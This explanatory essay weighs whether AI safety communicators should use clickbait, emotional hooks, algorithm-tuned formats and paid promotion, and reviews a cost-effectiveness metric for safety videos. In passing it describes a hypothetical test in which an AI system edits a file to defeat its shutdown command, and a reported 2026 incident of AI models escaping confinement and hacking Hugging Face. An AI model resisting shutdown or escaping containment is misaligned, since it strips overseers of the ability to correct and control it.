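# Should AI safety communicators use clickbait, emotional hooks and paid promotion?

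## What attention-optimized tactics are and how the dispute began

An attention-optimized tactic is a choice about packaging, emotion, format or distribution that a communicator makes mainly to get more people to click, watch or share. Advertisers and entertainers use such tactics with little debate, but people who warn about AI risk disagree about them. AI risk here means the risk that advanced AI causes a catastrophe, up to human extinction. Some communicators test thumbnails against each other, open their videos with frightening scenes, buy adverts and pay popular video-makers to cover the subject. Others think these tactics damage the message and, in time, the people who deliver it.

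Much of the early concern about AI risk came from two overlapping communities. Effective altruists try to do the most good with limited time and money, and many of them put AI at or near the top of their priorities. Rationalists, whose main forum is the website LessWrong, try to reason more accurately and catch their own biases. Both groups prize careful argument, so they debated attention-optimized tactics as a matter of principle rather than as a routine marketing decision. Many outsiders reject the warning itself. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026), most AI experts in universities and industry see no scientific basis for warnings of an imminent threat to the whole species.

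### How a video platform decides what to show

Much of the argument concerns online video, especially on YouTube. An impression occurs when YouTube shows a viewer a video's title and thumbnail, the small picture that represents the video, for example on the home page, beside another video or in search results. The click-through rate is the share of impressions that lead to a view. Half of all channels and videos have a rate between 2% and 10%, according to YouTube's *Impressions & click-through-rate FAQs*.

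Clicks alone turned out to be a poor guide to what people wanted. An engineer who helped build YouTube's recommendation system gives the example of a tennis fan in 2011 who looks for footage of a Wimbledon match, clicks on one likely thumbnail after another, and keeps finding someone in a bedroom talking about the match. Each click looked like a sign of interest in a video the fan didn't want. In 2012 YouTube began to count watch time as well, and views immediately fell by 20%. Later it added surveys that ask viewers to rate a video from one to five stars. Only time spent on videos with four or five stars counts as "valued watchtime", and since not everyone answers surveys, a machine-learning model predicts the missing ratings. The system also uses likes, dislikes and shares, and how much weight it gives them varies by viewer.

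Then the audience grows or it doesn't. YouTube's *Decoding CTR & impressions in your Analytics* works through a made-up case. A video's first 10,000 impressions go mostly to the channel's loyal fans, and 9% of them lead to a click, which makes about 900 views. Because the video does well with the fans, YouTube offers it to strangers. A week later it has 100,000 impressions and a click-through rate of 3.5%, or 3,500 views. The rate has dropped by more than half and the audience has nearly quadrupled. (On these numbers, fewer than 3% of the later impressions produced a click.)

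The widening can stop at any point. A video on an obscure subject may please everyone who cares about the subject but stop spreading once it has reached them all. A video on a popular subject may lose to bigger channels, because YouTube ranks each video against everything else the same viewer might watch. This competition is hard for communicators to avoid, since recommendations drive more viewing on YouTube than search or subscriptions do. A channel that relies on people who already search for "AI alignment" has a small audience. To reach anyone else, its videos have to compete with cooking and football videos for a place on the home page.

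### Four families of tactic

Each step in this process gives a communicator something to work on.

Packaging, which means the title and thumbnail, affects whether people click on a video. It is not dishonest in itself, and YouTube coaches creators in it. In its own example, YouTube suggests replacing the title "In-depth analysis of economics in the coffee market" with one that starts "Why Is Your Coffee So Expensive?" The subject stays the same, but more people can see why they might care.

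Emotional hooks affect how long people watch. A hook is the opening few seconds of a video, written to keep the viewer from leaving. Fear, curiosity and the start of a story all serve this purpose. The emotion often continues past the opening, so this category also includes the broader choice to tell a frightening story instead of giving a lecture.

A third family of tactics is algorithm-tuned formats, in which the communicator chooses a piece's length, pace, subject or form according to what a platform tends to recommend. Examples include a one-minute vertical clip for TikTok, a half-hour documentary for YouTube, or a piece on whatever AI story is in the news that week. YouTube tells creators to ask whether their audience likes their work instead of whether the algorithm does. The two questions are closer than this advice suggests, because the algorithm uses measurements of whether people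 clicked, stayed and felt satisfied. Those measurements don't show whether people came away with an accurate idea.

YouTube also checks videos on news and scientific subjects. Human evaluators judge how authoritative a channel or video is, based partly on the speaker's reputation and whether the content does what it set out to do. The company trains its system on their judgments and demotes videos the system rates "borderline", such as those claiming that the moon landing was faked. This filter probably catches a good deal of flat-earth material, but it seems far too coarse to separate a careful account of AI risk from a careless one.

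Finally, communicators can pay for distribution. An organization can pay YouTube to run a video as an advert, or pay a sponsored creator, an independent video-maker who already has an audience, to cover the subject. Views from adverts are called paid views, while those from recommendations, search or sharing are called organic views. A sponsored video falls between the two, because the organization pays to have the subject covered but the video still has to hold the channel's viewers and earn recommendations like any other.

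Someone can object to one of these tactics but not the others. For example, a dry lecture can have a large advertising budget without frightening anyone, and a terrifying film can have no paid promotion.

### Attractive and misleading packaging

"Clickbait" covers both honest and dishonest ways of winning a click, which confuses a lot of arguments about it. A hypothetical ten-minute video might describe a laboratory test in which, in 7 of 100 runs, an AI system edited a file so that a shutdown command failed. The video could be titled "Why Did This AI Disable Its Own Off Switch?" or "This AI Has Escaped and Nobody Can Turn It Off". Either would probably draw more clicks than the title of a journal article. Viewers who click on the first title get roughly what they expected, an explanation of why an AI system disabled its off switch, while those who click on the second watch for ten minutes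 without seeing an escape.

YouTube's rules draw a similar line. YouTube (2024) announced tougher enforcement, beginning in India, against "egregious clickbait", where a title or thumbnail makes a claim that the video does not deliver. One example was a title announcing the president's resignation on a video that never addresses a resignation. YouTube's current *Spam Policy* forbids "maliciously misleading" titles and images, and a channel that breaks it can lose its advertising income or be removed from the site. In both cases, the test is whether the video delivers what the title promises, regardless of how alarming the title is.

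The company also maintains that misleading packaging is self-defeating because viewers leave early, which lowers the average viewing time and leads YouTube to recommend the video less. There is some support for this: when YouTube demoted salacious and tabloid-style videos, watch time on the site rose by 0.5% over two and a half months, contrary to what one would expect if viewers simply wanted more of them. But this only penalizes a misleading title if viewers notice the trick and leave. If the ten-minute video never quite makes clear that the AI system stayed in the laboratory, people who clicked on the second title might watch to the end and come away satisfied but misinformed.

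The first title is imperfect too, because it leaves out the 93 runs in which the off switch worked. Omissions of that size are harder to judge. No platform rule covers them, and the video can supply what the title left out, but people who scroll past see only the title.

### From elite outreach to funded video

For about a decade, AI safety advocates put most of their effort into persuading a small number of influential people. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars on grants and nonprofits that urged elite institutions to take existential risk from AI seriously. People trained with this money found work in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the US government. Effective altruists held back from the general public partly because they worried that a complicated idea loses its qualifications as it spreads to a mass audience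 (the "fidelity model"), and partly because many of them distrusted symmetric tactics, which work as well for false claims as for true ones.

The caution was never a ban, and by 2022 people were openly debating it. Some of that debate is collected in *Public communication on AI safety*, an index of posts on the EA Forum, effective altruists' main discussion site. One post from March 2022 is titled "AI Risk is like Terminator; Stop Saying it's Not". In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments, and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *Time* magazine that the world should shut AI development down. Within days, a contributor to the forum urged people to keep seeking press coverage. By January 2024 contributors were asking whether fear is productive and whether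 "principled mass-outreach" is possible.

Yudkowsky's article persuaded John Sherman, a former investigative journalist with Peabody and Emmy awards, who started a podcast, *For Humanity*, to warn the public. In its 24th episode, he complained that his own allies, rationalists and effective altruists who expected AI to bring about a disaster, refused to use ordinary marketing because they wanted to keep their reasoning pure. The complaint stung because rationalists themselves talk a great deal about instrumental rationality, the skill of choosing means that achieve one's ends.

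One rationalist who discussed it partly agreed, arguing that a norm such as "aim to explain, not persuade" protects a place where people can think clearly but also rules out much of what collective action needs. The rationalist proposed leaving the forum as it is and building the campaigning organizations somewhere else. That is roughly what happened, whether or not Sherman had anything to do with it.

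Some of the channels already existed. Robert Miles has explained technical questions of AI safety on YouTube for about ten years, and nearly everyone Abramovitch asked for names of AI safety communicators thought of him first (*How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*). Rational Animations makes animated films about AI safety, good reasoning and altruistic causes, and has relied largely on philanthropic grants. Siliconversations uses stick figures and jokes to cover AI safety and the conduct of AI companies. Drew Spartz makes mini-documentaries about AI risk for a general audience. His channel, AI Species, now usually called Species, has more than 300,000 subscribers. AI in Context belongs to 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice to people who want to work on pressing problems. *Media channels* (2026), a directory of AI safety resources, describes the channel's output as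 cinematic stories about what is happening in AI.

In 2025 the number of people and groups working around these channels grew quickly. Messinger (2025), in *What's going on in video in AI Safety these days?*, lists many organizations, YouTubers, TikTokers and film-makers working on the subject, but is deliberately vague about one group, people with experience of Netflix pitches and of political campaigns on social media. Messinger helps to run AI in Context, so the list includes her own competitors and collaborators. Several of the names on it mattered more for their money or contacts than for their own videos. ControlAI, a British nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, pays established creators to cover it. The Future of Life Institute funds creators through its *Digital Media Accelerator*, which had backed 30 projects by April 2026. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit best known for a 2023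 statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, has used independent creators to publicize its research. Manifund, a website through which donors fund individual projects, supported several video-makers and published Abramovitch's attempt to work out which channels were the most cost-effective.

The next step was to train new communicators. Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic security engineer who founded the research nonprofit Palisade Research, had come to think that there was plenty of research on how AI systems can evade human control but too few people explaining it to the public. Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators* pitched the idea to would-be creators as "an opportunity for attention arbitrage", meaning a chance to buy people's attention while it was still cheap. The plan became the Frame Fellowship, which Akshyae Singh started with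 Austin Chen of Manifund.

Frame chose 11 creators from more than 150 applicants for its first cohort, which ran in San Francisco from January to March 2026. Singh (2026), reporting on his own programme in *The Quest To Find The Next Big Communicators In AI Safety*, says they made over 260 pieces of content in eight weeks and reached an estimated seven million views. Some came from climate activism and one from BookTok, the part of TikTok that recommends novels, and most were new to the vocabulary of AI safety. Six in ten left with funding, contracts or partnerships from organizations including the Future of Life Institute and ControlAI. Frame picked 14 more creators for its second cohort, which Singh scheduled for August to November 2026.

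## The case for wider reach and the case for restraint

The Frame Fellowship trains people to reach millions of viewers, on the assumption that an audience that large is worth having. Effective altruists doubted this for about a decade, and some still do. Deciding whether to seek a large audience comes before choosing thumbnails or adverts, because these are of little use to someone who wants to persuade thirty officials.

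### Why seek a mass audience

One argument for wider reach is that time may be short. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit that Yudkowsky founded, wants governments to halt the development of the most advanced AI systems worldwide. In MIRI's strategy for making that case, published in May 2024, communications manager Gretta Duleba writes that AI companies keep training more powerful systems and that sweeping legislation does not seem close (MIRI, 2024). On this view, communicators may not have time to wait for good arguments to filter through universities and think tanks.

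Urgency is a weaker argument for attention-optimized tactics than it seems, though. If disaster is three years away, a campaigner can ignore harms that would take twenty years to appear, but a campaign that discredits itself in its first year has little time to recover. Short timelines favour tactics that work quickly and do their damage slowly, and clickbait may not be one of them.

The political argument seems stronger. MIRI mainly wants to reach policymakers, their staff and their advisers, but also the general public, because elected officials like to please their constituents. 80,000 Hours' *Feel powerless about AI risk* says large majorities in the US, Europe and Australia already think AI is advancing dangerously fast but don't yet treat the issue as extremely important. It argues that if the issue became one of a country's top two or three priorities, politicians would fear being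 blamed for a disaster that people had warned them about.

Some evidence for this comes from a critical essay, AI as Normal Technology's *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement*, which argues that extinction warnings are sincere but wrong, and that they set back AI safety. The essay also describes how governments ignored careful warnings about pandemics. At least 11 high-level panels have made recommendations since the 2009 flu pandemic, and governments never carried out most of those recommendations, although a 2019 report put the cost of adequate preparation at $1 to $2 per person per year in most countries. The essay attributes this to voters, who reward spending on relief but not on preparedness. So sound arguments reached the right officials for a decade and achieved little. A viral campaign might not have worked either, since COVID gave pandemics more publicity than any campaign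 could buy, and governments still funded only a fraction of what was needed.

Some also complain that good material changes nothing if nobody sees it. In July 2026 MIRI helped fund Plz Don't Kill Us, a month-long camp in Berkeley where nearly 60 creators each had to post a short video every day. Transformer's *Plz Don’t Kill Us*, a report from the camp, compares two attempts to correct false claims about how much water data centres use. Andy Masley's very long Substack essay got 452 likes. A TikTok by Avisha NessAiver, a science communicator and one of the camp's fellows, got over 800,000 likes and more than six million views.

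A like on TikTok costs the viewer less than a like at the end of a very long essay, so the ratio flatters the video. NessAiver also had to make a second video to add nuance that the first one lacked. And sometimes one reader matters more than a million viewers. US Representative Greg Casar became worried about extinction after reading *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book by Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares, according to the newsletter thezvi, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*. (The book's title would do well on a thumbnail.)

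Supporters of wider reach also point out that their opponents campaign aggressively. The venture capital firm a16z ran an eight-week bootcamp for content creators in 2026, and its co-founder Marc Andreessen called the AI safety movement a "Berkeley lifestyle grift" funded by dark money in a post on X. But copying an opponent's methods only makes sense if they work for the opponent. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican campaigner who now works on AI risk, told the podcast host Liron Shapira in *Can Republicans STOP AI Doom* that even trillions of dollars from big technology companies probably won't change public opinion much, because Americans don't trust the source. Steinhauser is not a neutral observer, but if he is right, safety groups that rely on Silicon Valley money should worry about the same distrust.

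### The fidelity model

The best-known argument for restraint comes from the Centre for Effective Altruism. *The fidelity model of spreading ideas* (Vaughan, 2017) compares the spread of an idea to the children's game in which a whispered message gets garbled as it passes down a line. Fidelity is how much of the original idea survives. It depends on how many ideas a channel has room for, how much nuance each idea gets, whether people are in a setting where they might change their minds, and whether the speaker can adjust after seeing what listeners misunderstood. A long conversation in person does well on all four factors, while a heated political argument on Twitter fails on all of them.

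Vaughan's main example is "earning to give", the idea that some people can do more good by taking a well-paid job and donating much of the salary than by working for a charity. The full argument depends on questions such as who would take the job if you didn't, and a philosopher in the movement needed 15 pages to set it out. Newspapers turned it into headlines such as "Join Wall Street. Save the world." Before long, people were telling effective altruists that their movement was about making as much money as possible.

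A second model explains why spreading a garbled version of an idea might be worse than not spreading it. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher in the movement, separated awareness (how much people know about an idea) from inclination (how favourably they feel about it). Vaughan argues that if publicity raises awareness but not inclination, it can win some supporters now and still shrink the number who might ever join, because the rest have met the idea in a bad form and dismissed it. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Models of Community Building* warns that each of its simple models obscures important issues. This one doesn't account for how long a bad first impression lasts, which the case for restraint depends on heavily.

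Following the fidelity model, the Centre shifted from mass media, which had been a key part of its work, to books, podcasts, conferences, local groups and academic research.

A campaigner with more than six years' experience of social media replied in *Why we're getting the fidelity model wrong*, a post labelled as an unpolished draft. The campaigner accepts that long conversations and books should come first but rejects the conclusion that organizations should stay off social media, arguing that people will discuss the ideas there anyway, and if nobody presents them well, strangers will learn them from critics or half-informed fans. This is a good argument for using social media, but it gives little support to frightening thumbnails, because the campaigner wants organizations to post the most faithful version that the medium allows.

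How much fidelity matters also depends on what the communicator wants people to do. Voters don't need to follow the technical case to cast a vote or send an email. They only need to believe that powerful AI is dangerous and that a particular bill would help. The risk is that alarmed voters support the wrong demand. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, cites a Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 77% of respondents worried that data centres would raise electricity prices. A voter with a general dislike of AI might help to block a local data centre and consider the matter settled, while the same company trains the same system in another state. A message to voters can therefore give rough reasons as long as it makes an exact request. Lawmakers need more than rough reasons. MIRI expects them to bargain any strong law down into something useless unless they understand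 the danger themselves.

Career changes raise the stakes for each person, because someone who acts on a garbled idea can lose years. But few people change careers because of one video. Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse's first contact with AI safety was about as shallow as a headline, and her later reading led her to change careers. In 2023 she was writing web articles for prospective postgraduates when she noticed competitors using AI to produce similar ones. She came across interviews with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI who had just left Google to speak about its dangers, and kept reading. She later spent a year as digital communications officer at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

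MIRI plans for people to move from "wave" content, such as social media posts and talk-show appearances, to "rock" content, such as books and a website, which should stay useful for years. Someone might hear a warning on a talk show, look up the book, then subscribe to a newsletter. A rough first contact does little harm if it leads people to read more. But most people never do, so the hook is the only message they get. Hastings-Woodhouse told Shapira that she finds it confusing that so many people can see a headline about AI killing everyone and not feel compelled to find out whether it's true.

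Accuracy matters most when the goal is technical understanding, because the qualifications are most of what there is to learn. A viewer who remembers that an AI system disabled its off switch, but not how rarely it did so, misunderstands how the system behaves.

### Symmetric tactics and honest content

Less than six weeks before Vaughan's essay, the blogger Scott Alexander published a different objection, which applies even when a message reaches its audience undistorted. In the central passage, quoted on the LessWrong page *Asymmetric Weapons*, he calls logical debate an asymmetric weapon because, in ideal conditions, people who are right can present stronger evidence than people who are wrong. Narrative and rhetoric don't give them this advantage, so Alexander calls them symmetric weapons in a later essay, *Asymmetric Weapons Gone Bad* (2019). For example, a well-tested thumbnail will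 bring viewers to a video about AI risk whether the video warns of the risk or denies it.

A tactic that gives truth no advantage can still have a large effect, especially if only one side uses it. If one side refuses on principle to buy adverts, most people hear only the other side, whereas adverts from both sides may roughly cancel out and leave people to decide based on the arguments.

Alexander also hedges his claim, which assumes that everyone is charitable, intelligent and wise. He allows that these conditions may never occur, and they don't occur in the comments under a popular video. *Asymmetric institution*, a page on Issa Rice's wiki, adds that more reasoning doesn't always produce more accurate beliefs, since people can argue themselves out of a sensible precaution such as staying off the phone. So argument probably has a real but small advantage over showmanship in the places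 where most people encounter AI safety.

Honest content only partly answers the objection to symmetric tactics, which work as well for false claims as for true ones. It rules out deception, but the communicator may still be sincerely wrong, as *AI as Normal Technology* argues is the case with extinction warnings. If this criticism is right, an honest creator with excellent thumbnails is spreading a mistake, and the view count won't reveal it.

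Giving viewers the means to disagree helps. The ten-minute video about the off switch could mention the uneventful runs, link to the test and explain why some researchers find it unimpressive. Viewers drawn in by the packaging could then still base their conclusions on the evidence. This seems to me a reasonable compromise, though the caveats take up screen time and some viewers will leave during them.

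MIRI tries to combine wide reach with rigorous argument. It wants interviews, books, videos and possibly a film, but looks for writers who "know how to restrict themselves to valid arguments". It also refuses to soften its message for political effect, partly because it thinks audiences can tell when someone is manipulating them. CJ the X, a video essayist who has advised MIRI, thinks this isn't enough. CJ told Transformer that the organizers of Plz Don't Kill Us need to lose control of the narrative, and doubted that they were "willing to let go of being right", though by Alexander's argument being right is their only advantage.

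### Trust, and who joins

People who favour restraint also worry about reputation. Someone who has decided that AI safety is a racket may not listen again for years, whereas a communicator can quickly win back a lost click. Leicht raises a similar worry about money in *The Flood*, warning that political spending on AI safety will galvanize opponents and raise suspicion if it is too narrowly directed and too visible, and could even discredit the whole issue.

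MIRI draws a different conclusion from the same concern. It accepts that being blunt may lose it invitations in the short term, but expects to keep a reputation for straight talking. This reasoning supports saying alarming things one believes, but not exaggerating them in a title.

Restraint doesn't protect communicators from attack, either. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a thread on X that accused it and its rival OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. He had barely any online following, but Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* reports that supporters of faster AI development called his exit part of a coordinated plot. Coxon says he made the decision alone and then asked friends and members of the AI safety community for advice. Groups with some funders connected to effective altruism quickly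 amplified his statements. Opponents would probably have attacked him anyway, but they could cite these connections to support their accusation.

The last worry is that people who join a movement because it frightened them may be prone to act on that fear. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and police arrested a 20-year-old man who had written online about existential risk. He had reportedly posted 34 messages in the public chat server of PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence.

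One arrest can't show that alarming messages attract dangerous people, let alone how often they do. The public reaction may matter more. People who followed AI closely quickly condemned the attack, while many strangers on Reddit and Instagram cheered it, and one asked where to donate to a bail fund. Communicators who seek a mass audience can't choose who is in it or what grudges those people bring.

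Small movements can reason badly too. Transformer describes a protest in March 2026 that drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white, and argues that the field may need a broader base to achieve its goals. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, complains that a religious energy at the leading AI companies distorts their employees' forecasts. Those employees were not recruited through clickbait. MIRI's answer is to keep talking to technical experts even as it seeks public support, because it wants people who can test its claims.

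### A break-even example

Suppose a video with a plain title gets 100,000 viewers and persuades 5% of them, or 5,000 people, that AI risk deserves government action. A more dramatic title doubles the audience to 200,000 but lowers the share persuaded. If that share falls to 2.5%, the video still persuades 5,000 people, and the gain disappears. In general, a tactic that doubles the audience persuades more people only if the share persuaded falls by less than half.

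That is generous for a tactic that changes only the title. If the original 100,000 viewers would have come anyway and the new title doesn't put them off, 5,000 of them are still persuaded. If just 1% of the newcomers are persuaded too, the total rises to 6,000 even though the average falls to 3%. The average can drop below 2.5% only if the new title makes the video less convincing to people who would have watched the plain version, or turns some newcomers against a view they already held.

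The larger danger comes from people who see the dramatic title but never watch. Suppose two million people scroll past it, and some of them decide that AI safety is hype. If one in ten of those would otherwise have been persuaded later, then losing the trust of ten people offsets persuading one viewer.

| Share of 200,000 viewers persuaded | People persuaded | Gain over the plain title | Onlookers losing trust that would cancel the gain |
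|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10,000 | 5,000 | 50,000 (2.5%) |
| 4% | 8,000 | 3,000 | 30,000 (1.5%) |
| 3% | 6,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 (0.5%) |
| 2.5% | 5,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 2% | 4,000 | −1,000 | Already a loss |

The result depends heavily on how many of the onlookers who lose trust would otherwise have been persuaded later. In the 4% row, if half would have been, losing the trust of 0.3% of onlookers cancels the gain. If only one in a hundred would have been, the loss has to reach 15%. These percentages count only distrust beyond what the plain title would have caused.

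A creator can see the doubled audience on a dashboard within a day, but the loss of trust is much harder to measure. To detect a fall from 50% to 48.5%, a survey would need roughly 17,000 people who had seen the dramatic title and as many who had seen the plain one. So a creator who relies on what is easy to measure will tend to choose the dramatic title whether or not it does more good. The example also counts every persuaded person equally, although persuading a senator matters more than persuading a teenager. The quality-adjusted viewer-minute (QAVM) is one attempt to account for such differences.

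### Whether attention is still scarce

Most of these arguments date from years when few people outside the field thought about AI risk. That changed in the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped confinement during internal testing and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, called it the first cyberattack that AI had conceived, designed and carried out. Also in July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development.

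Coxon resigned on 8 September. His post had more than 170 million views by the following week, according to Understanding AI's *How a single tweet transformed the AI safety debate*. CNN, CBS and Fox News interviewed him, and the gossip outlet TMZ asked Matt Damon about human extinction.

Others had said much the same before Coxon. Lichtenberg notes that Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and that Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about one million. Better packaging is unlikely to explain why Coxon reached so many more people. Lichtenberg points to a public that had already turned against data centres and to an "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. This can happen with false warnings as easily as true ones, so the size of Coxon's audience is no evidence that he was right, but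 it does suggest that timing can matter far more than a creator's choice of thumbnail.

AI has gained more attention than political priority. The pollster David Shor found that the importance voters attach to AI rose as much in one week as in the previous year, and that 64% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. But AI still ranked 22nd out of 39 issues, roughly level with crime. In Washington, Soares planned to meet one member of Congress and ended up meeting about six, who asked how much time was left and what they should do. By then the House of Representatives had begun a seven-week recess, and Understanding AI wrote that any AI legislation was unlikely to pass before the new year.

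The writing of Hastings-Woodhouse, by then an independent commentator, shows the change. On 27 July she published "We have been warned", on the Hugging Face hack. By 11 September, three days after Coxon's resignation, she was greeting newcomers with "Welcome, and also I'm sorry". A week later she published "What the hell just happened?", on AI safety's viral moment, and on 1 October she explained recursive self-improvement (AI systems building better AI systems) and what banning it would mean. Readers of that last piece already know there is something to worry about and need help deciding what to support.

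She also told Shapira that several friends outside the field now seem to be reaching the conclusions she reached about three and a half years ago. A communicator addressing people like these has less need for a frightening hook and more need for a clear second explanation. But in the same interview she marvels at how quickly people got used to phones that talk back in fluent English, and they may get used to these conclusions too. While the subject stays in the news, a careful explainer also has to compete with every other channel that has noticed AI gets clicks, so titles and thumbnails may matter more to a good video than they did when few others were making one.

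## Deciding what counts as success

A communicator who wants a large audience should decide what to count before choosing a title or format, because each measure favours different tactics. In September 2025, people on the EA Forum compared about ten AI safety channels, and the winner depended on the measure. Michaël Trazzi, who cuts interviews about AI into TikTok clips, came first on views per dollar. AI Species and Cognitive Revolution, an interview podcast, led on a score that included how long people watched and who they were. Trazzi would have put Siliconversations, which wasn't on the list, at the top because its viewers had sent more than 2,000 emails to politicians.

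If a funder pays per view, a sensible creator will make short clips with clickbait titles. The same creator will make longer videos and try to keep people watching if paid per minute watched, and will repeatedly ask viewers to sign up if paid per email address collected. A funder who chooses the measure after seeing the results can call nearly any of these videos a success, since most videos do well on at least one measure.

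### The quality-adjusted viewer-minute

Marcus Abramovitch wanted AI safety to have something like GiveWell, a charity evaluator that publishes estimates of how much good a dollar does in global health. He began with YouTube because its figures were the easiest to gather. He worked with Austin Chen of Manifund, which was thinking of funding more videos. They proposed this unit:

QAVM = views × video length × share watched × audience × fidelity × alignment

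The first three terms give viewer-minutes, the total time people spent watching. The other three are judgments.

The audience score measures how much it matters that these particular people are watching. A random person from anywhere in the world counts as 1. Scores normally range from 0.1 to 100, and most fall between 1 and 10, though Abramovitch would go as high as a billion for an audience of only the US president.

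Fidelity measures how well a video gets its message across and how important that message is. The average Robert Miles video scores 1. If someone would trade four minutes of another video for one minute of a Miles video, the other video scores 0.25. Scores normally range from 0.01 to 10.

Alignment runs from −1 to 1 and measures how close a video's message is to the one the scorer most wants to spread. If a scorer most wants viewers to move into AI safety careers and values a call to pause AI half as much, a video calling for a pause scores 0.5. A video urging companies to build AI as fast as possible might score −1, so each minute people watch would lower the total.

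Suppose a 12-minute video gets 100,000 views and the average viewer watches a third of it. That makes 400,000 viewer-minutes. An audience score of 4, fidelity of 0.5 and alignment of 0.8 multiply to 1.6, so the video earns 640,000 QAVM. If it cost $4,000, that is 160 QAVM per dollar.

Abramovitch wrote a script that collected the views and length of every video on a channel. Based on conversations with creators, he assumed that people watched 33% of each video, but he used a creator's own data where he could get it. He counted unpaid work as a cost, at the salary the person could have earned, because otherwise creators could look efficient for a while by not paying themselves. He then subtracted the channel's income from adverts and sponsors from its costs.

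Subtracting revenue from costs can change a channel's score a lot. Abramovitch put Cognitive Revolution's costs at $750,000 and its revenue at $500,000, so its net cost is $250,000 and its score is three times what it would be without the subtraction. There is a case for this, since a channel that covers its own costs needs fewer donations, but it means that the ranking partly measures how well a channel sells advertising.

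AI Species and Cognitive Revolution ranked highest, and well-produced YouTube videos of 5 to 30 minutes also did well. Short clips and most long podcasts did badly. Rational Animations had the most views but ranked eighth because it had spent about $4.4 million, which Abramovitch says is more than all the others combined. Good channels produced 150 to 300 quality-adjusted viewer minutes (QAVM) per dollar, or two and a half to five hours.

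Abramovitch also estimated how many viewer-minutes a dollar buys elsewhere. A YouTube advert costs about 3 cents per 15-second view, or about 8 viewer-minutes per dollar. A 30-second Super Bowl advert that costs $8 million and reaches 120 million people gets about the same number. Paying people the average world income to watch videos would get 10.

The comparison overstates the channels' advantage, because 150 to 300 is a quality-adjusted figure and 8 is not. Abramovitch suggests tripling the Super Bowl figure to 24 because its viewers are mostly American, which would put good channels 6 to 12 times ahead rather than 19 to 37. Comparing raw minutes is fairer. Mox told would-be fellows that a dollar spent on AI safety video yields about 120 viewer-minutes, 15 times as many as a YouTube advert. The advert figure also excludes the cost of making the advert, so video still seems a good buy,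 at least for someone who wants viewing time.

### The dispute over the ranking

Creators soon found mistakes in the original table. It listed Trazzi's TikTok clips at 18 viewer-minutes per dollar, but he calculated 389. He and Abramovitch disagreed partly about cost. Trazzi counted the $8,000 he had earned in four weeks of funded work, while Abramovitch counted 13 weeks at the same rate, or $26,000, and insisted on keeping that figure. Even at that cost, Trazzi's corrected viewing time gives 160 viewer-minutes per dollar. Trazzi also pointed out that the 17 million views listed for the Future of Life Institute's podcast belonged to the institute's whole channel, and that about 12 million came from three videos on autonomous weapons and nuclear war. The podcast itself had about a million.

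Miles also disputed Abramovitch's guess that his videos had cost $1 million over ten years and drawn 31.6 million viewer-minutes. He thought he had received only about $300,000. He counted 46 million minutes on his own channel and estimated another 97 million for his videos on Computerphile, a popular computer science channel. By his estimate, he was 12 to 15 times as cost-effective as he appeared in the table. Chen replied that the $1 million was meant to include the salary Miles had given up, which may explain the difference in cost but not in viewer-minutes.

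Errors this large would discredit a finished ranking. Chen said in defence that he and Abramovitch together had only about a quarter of a full-time job to spend on the project, so they preferred to publish early and correct mistakes in public. Abramovitch added that the post shouldn't cause large shifts in funding.

Better data would not settle the argument, because the subjective weights can matter more than the data. The normal ranges for audience and fidelity each span a factor of a thousand. Abramovitch's weights for Trazzi's clips multiplied to 0.1. Trazzi's own came to about 1, after he halved his fidelity score because another commenter found it implausible. At 160 viewer-minutes per dollar, the clips get 16 QAVM per dollar with Abramovitch's weights and about 160 with Trazzi's. So two people who agree on the viewing figures and costs can still disagree about whether the clips are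 among the worst investments on the list or as good as a strong YouTube channel. Abramovitch published his spreadsheet so that readers could enter their own weights, which makes the disagreement visible.

Miles's audience score of 12, three times that of Rational Animations, drew more criticism than any other weight. It rested on the informal survey in which Miles's name kept coming up first, and on three people who said they worked in AI safety because of his videos. But Abramovitch had met about 46 of the roughly 50 respondents around Mox, a San Francisco venue, or at a social event called Taco Tuesday, and he granted that this biased the sample towards San Francisco and AI safety. Trazzi thought the question favoured Miles because Miles had been making such videos the longest. He also doubted that the answers justified the score, since most of Miles's viewers may be nothing like the people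 at Mox, even if everyone there has watched him.

Abramovitch had a better argument for the high score. Many of Miles's viewers come from Computerphile, whose audience is largely young people who enjoy technical problems. Trading firms pay heavily to advertise to people like that. Even so, using Miles as the standard for fidelity makes most other channels look poor by comparison. One reader of Abramovitch's post suggested using Anthropic's videos instead, since they represent what the public would see if nobody funded independent creators.

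Michael Dickens, another commenter, objected to counting every minute equally. He suspected that the hundredth minute a person watches matters far less than the first, which would mean the formula overrates long videos. Someone else asked whether it would be better for 100 million people to watch a two-minute introduction or for 4 million to watch an hour-long one. Abramovitch wasn't sure, but he was fairly confident he would choose the hour-long video if 5 or 6 million people watched it. That would be 300 to 360 million minutes, against 200 million for the short video, so he seems to discount later minutes only modestly. If a video's value to a viewer grew with the square root of the time watched, about 18 million people would have to watch the hour-long video to match the short one.

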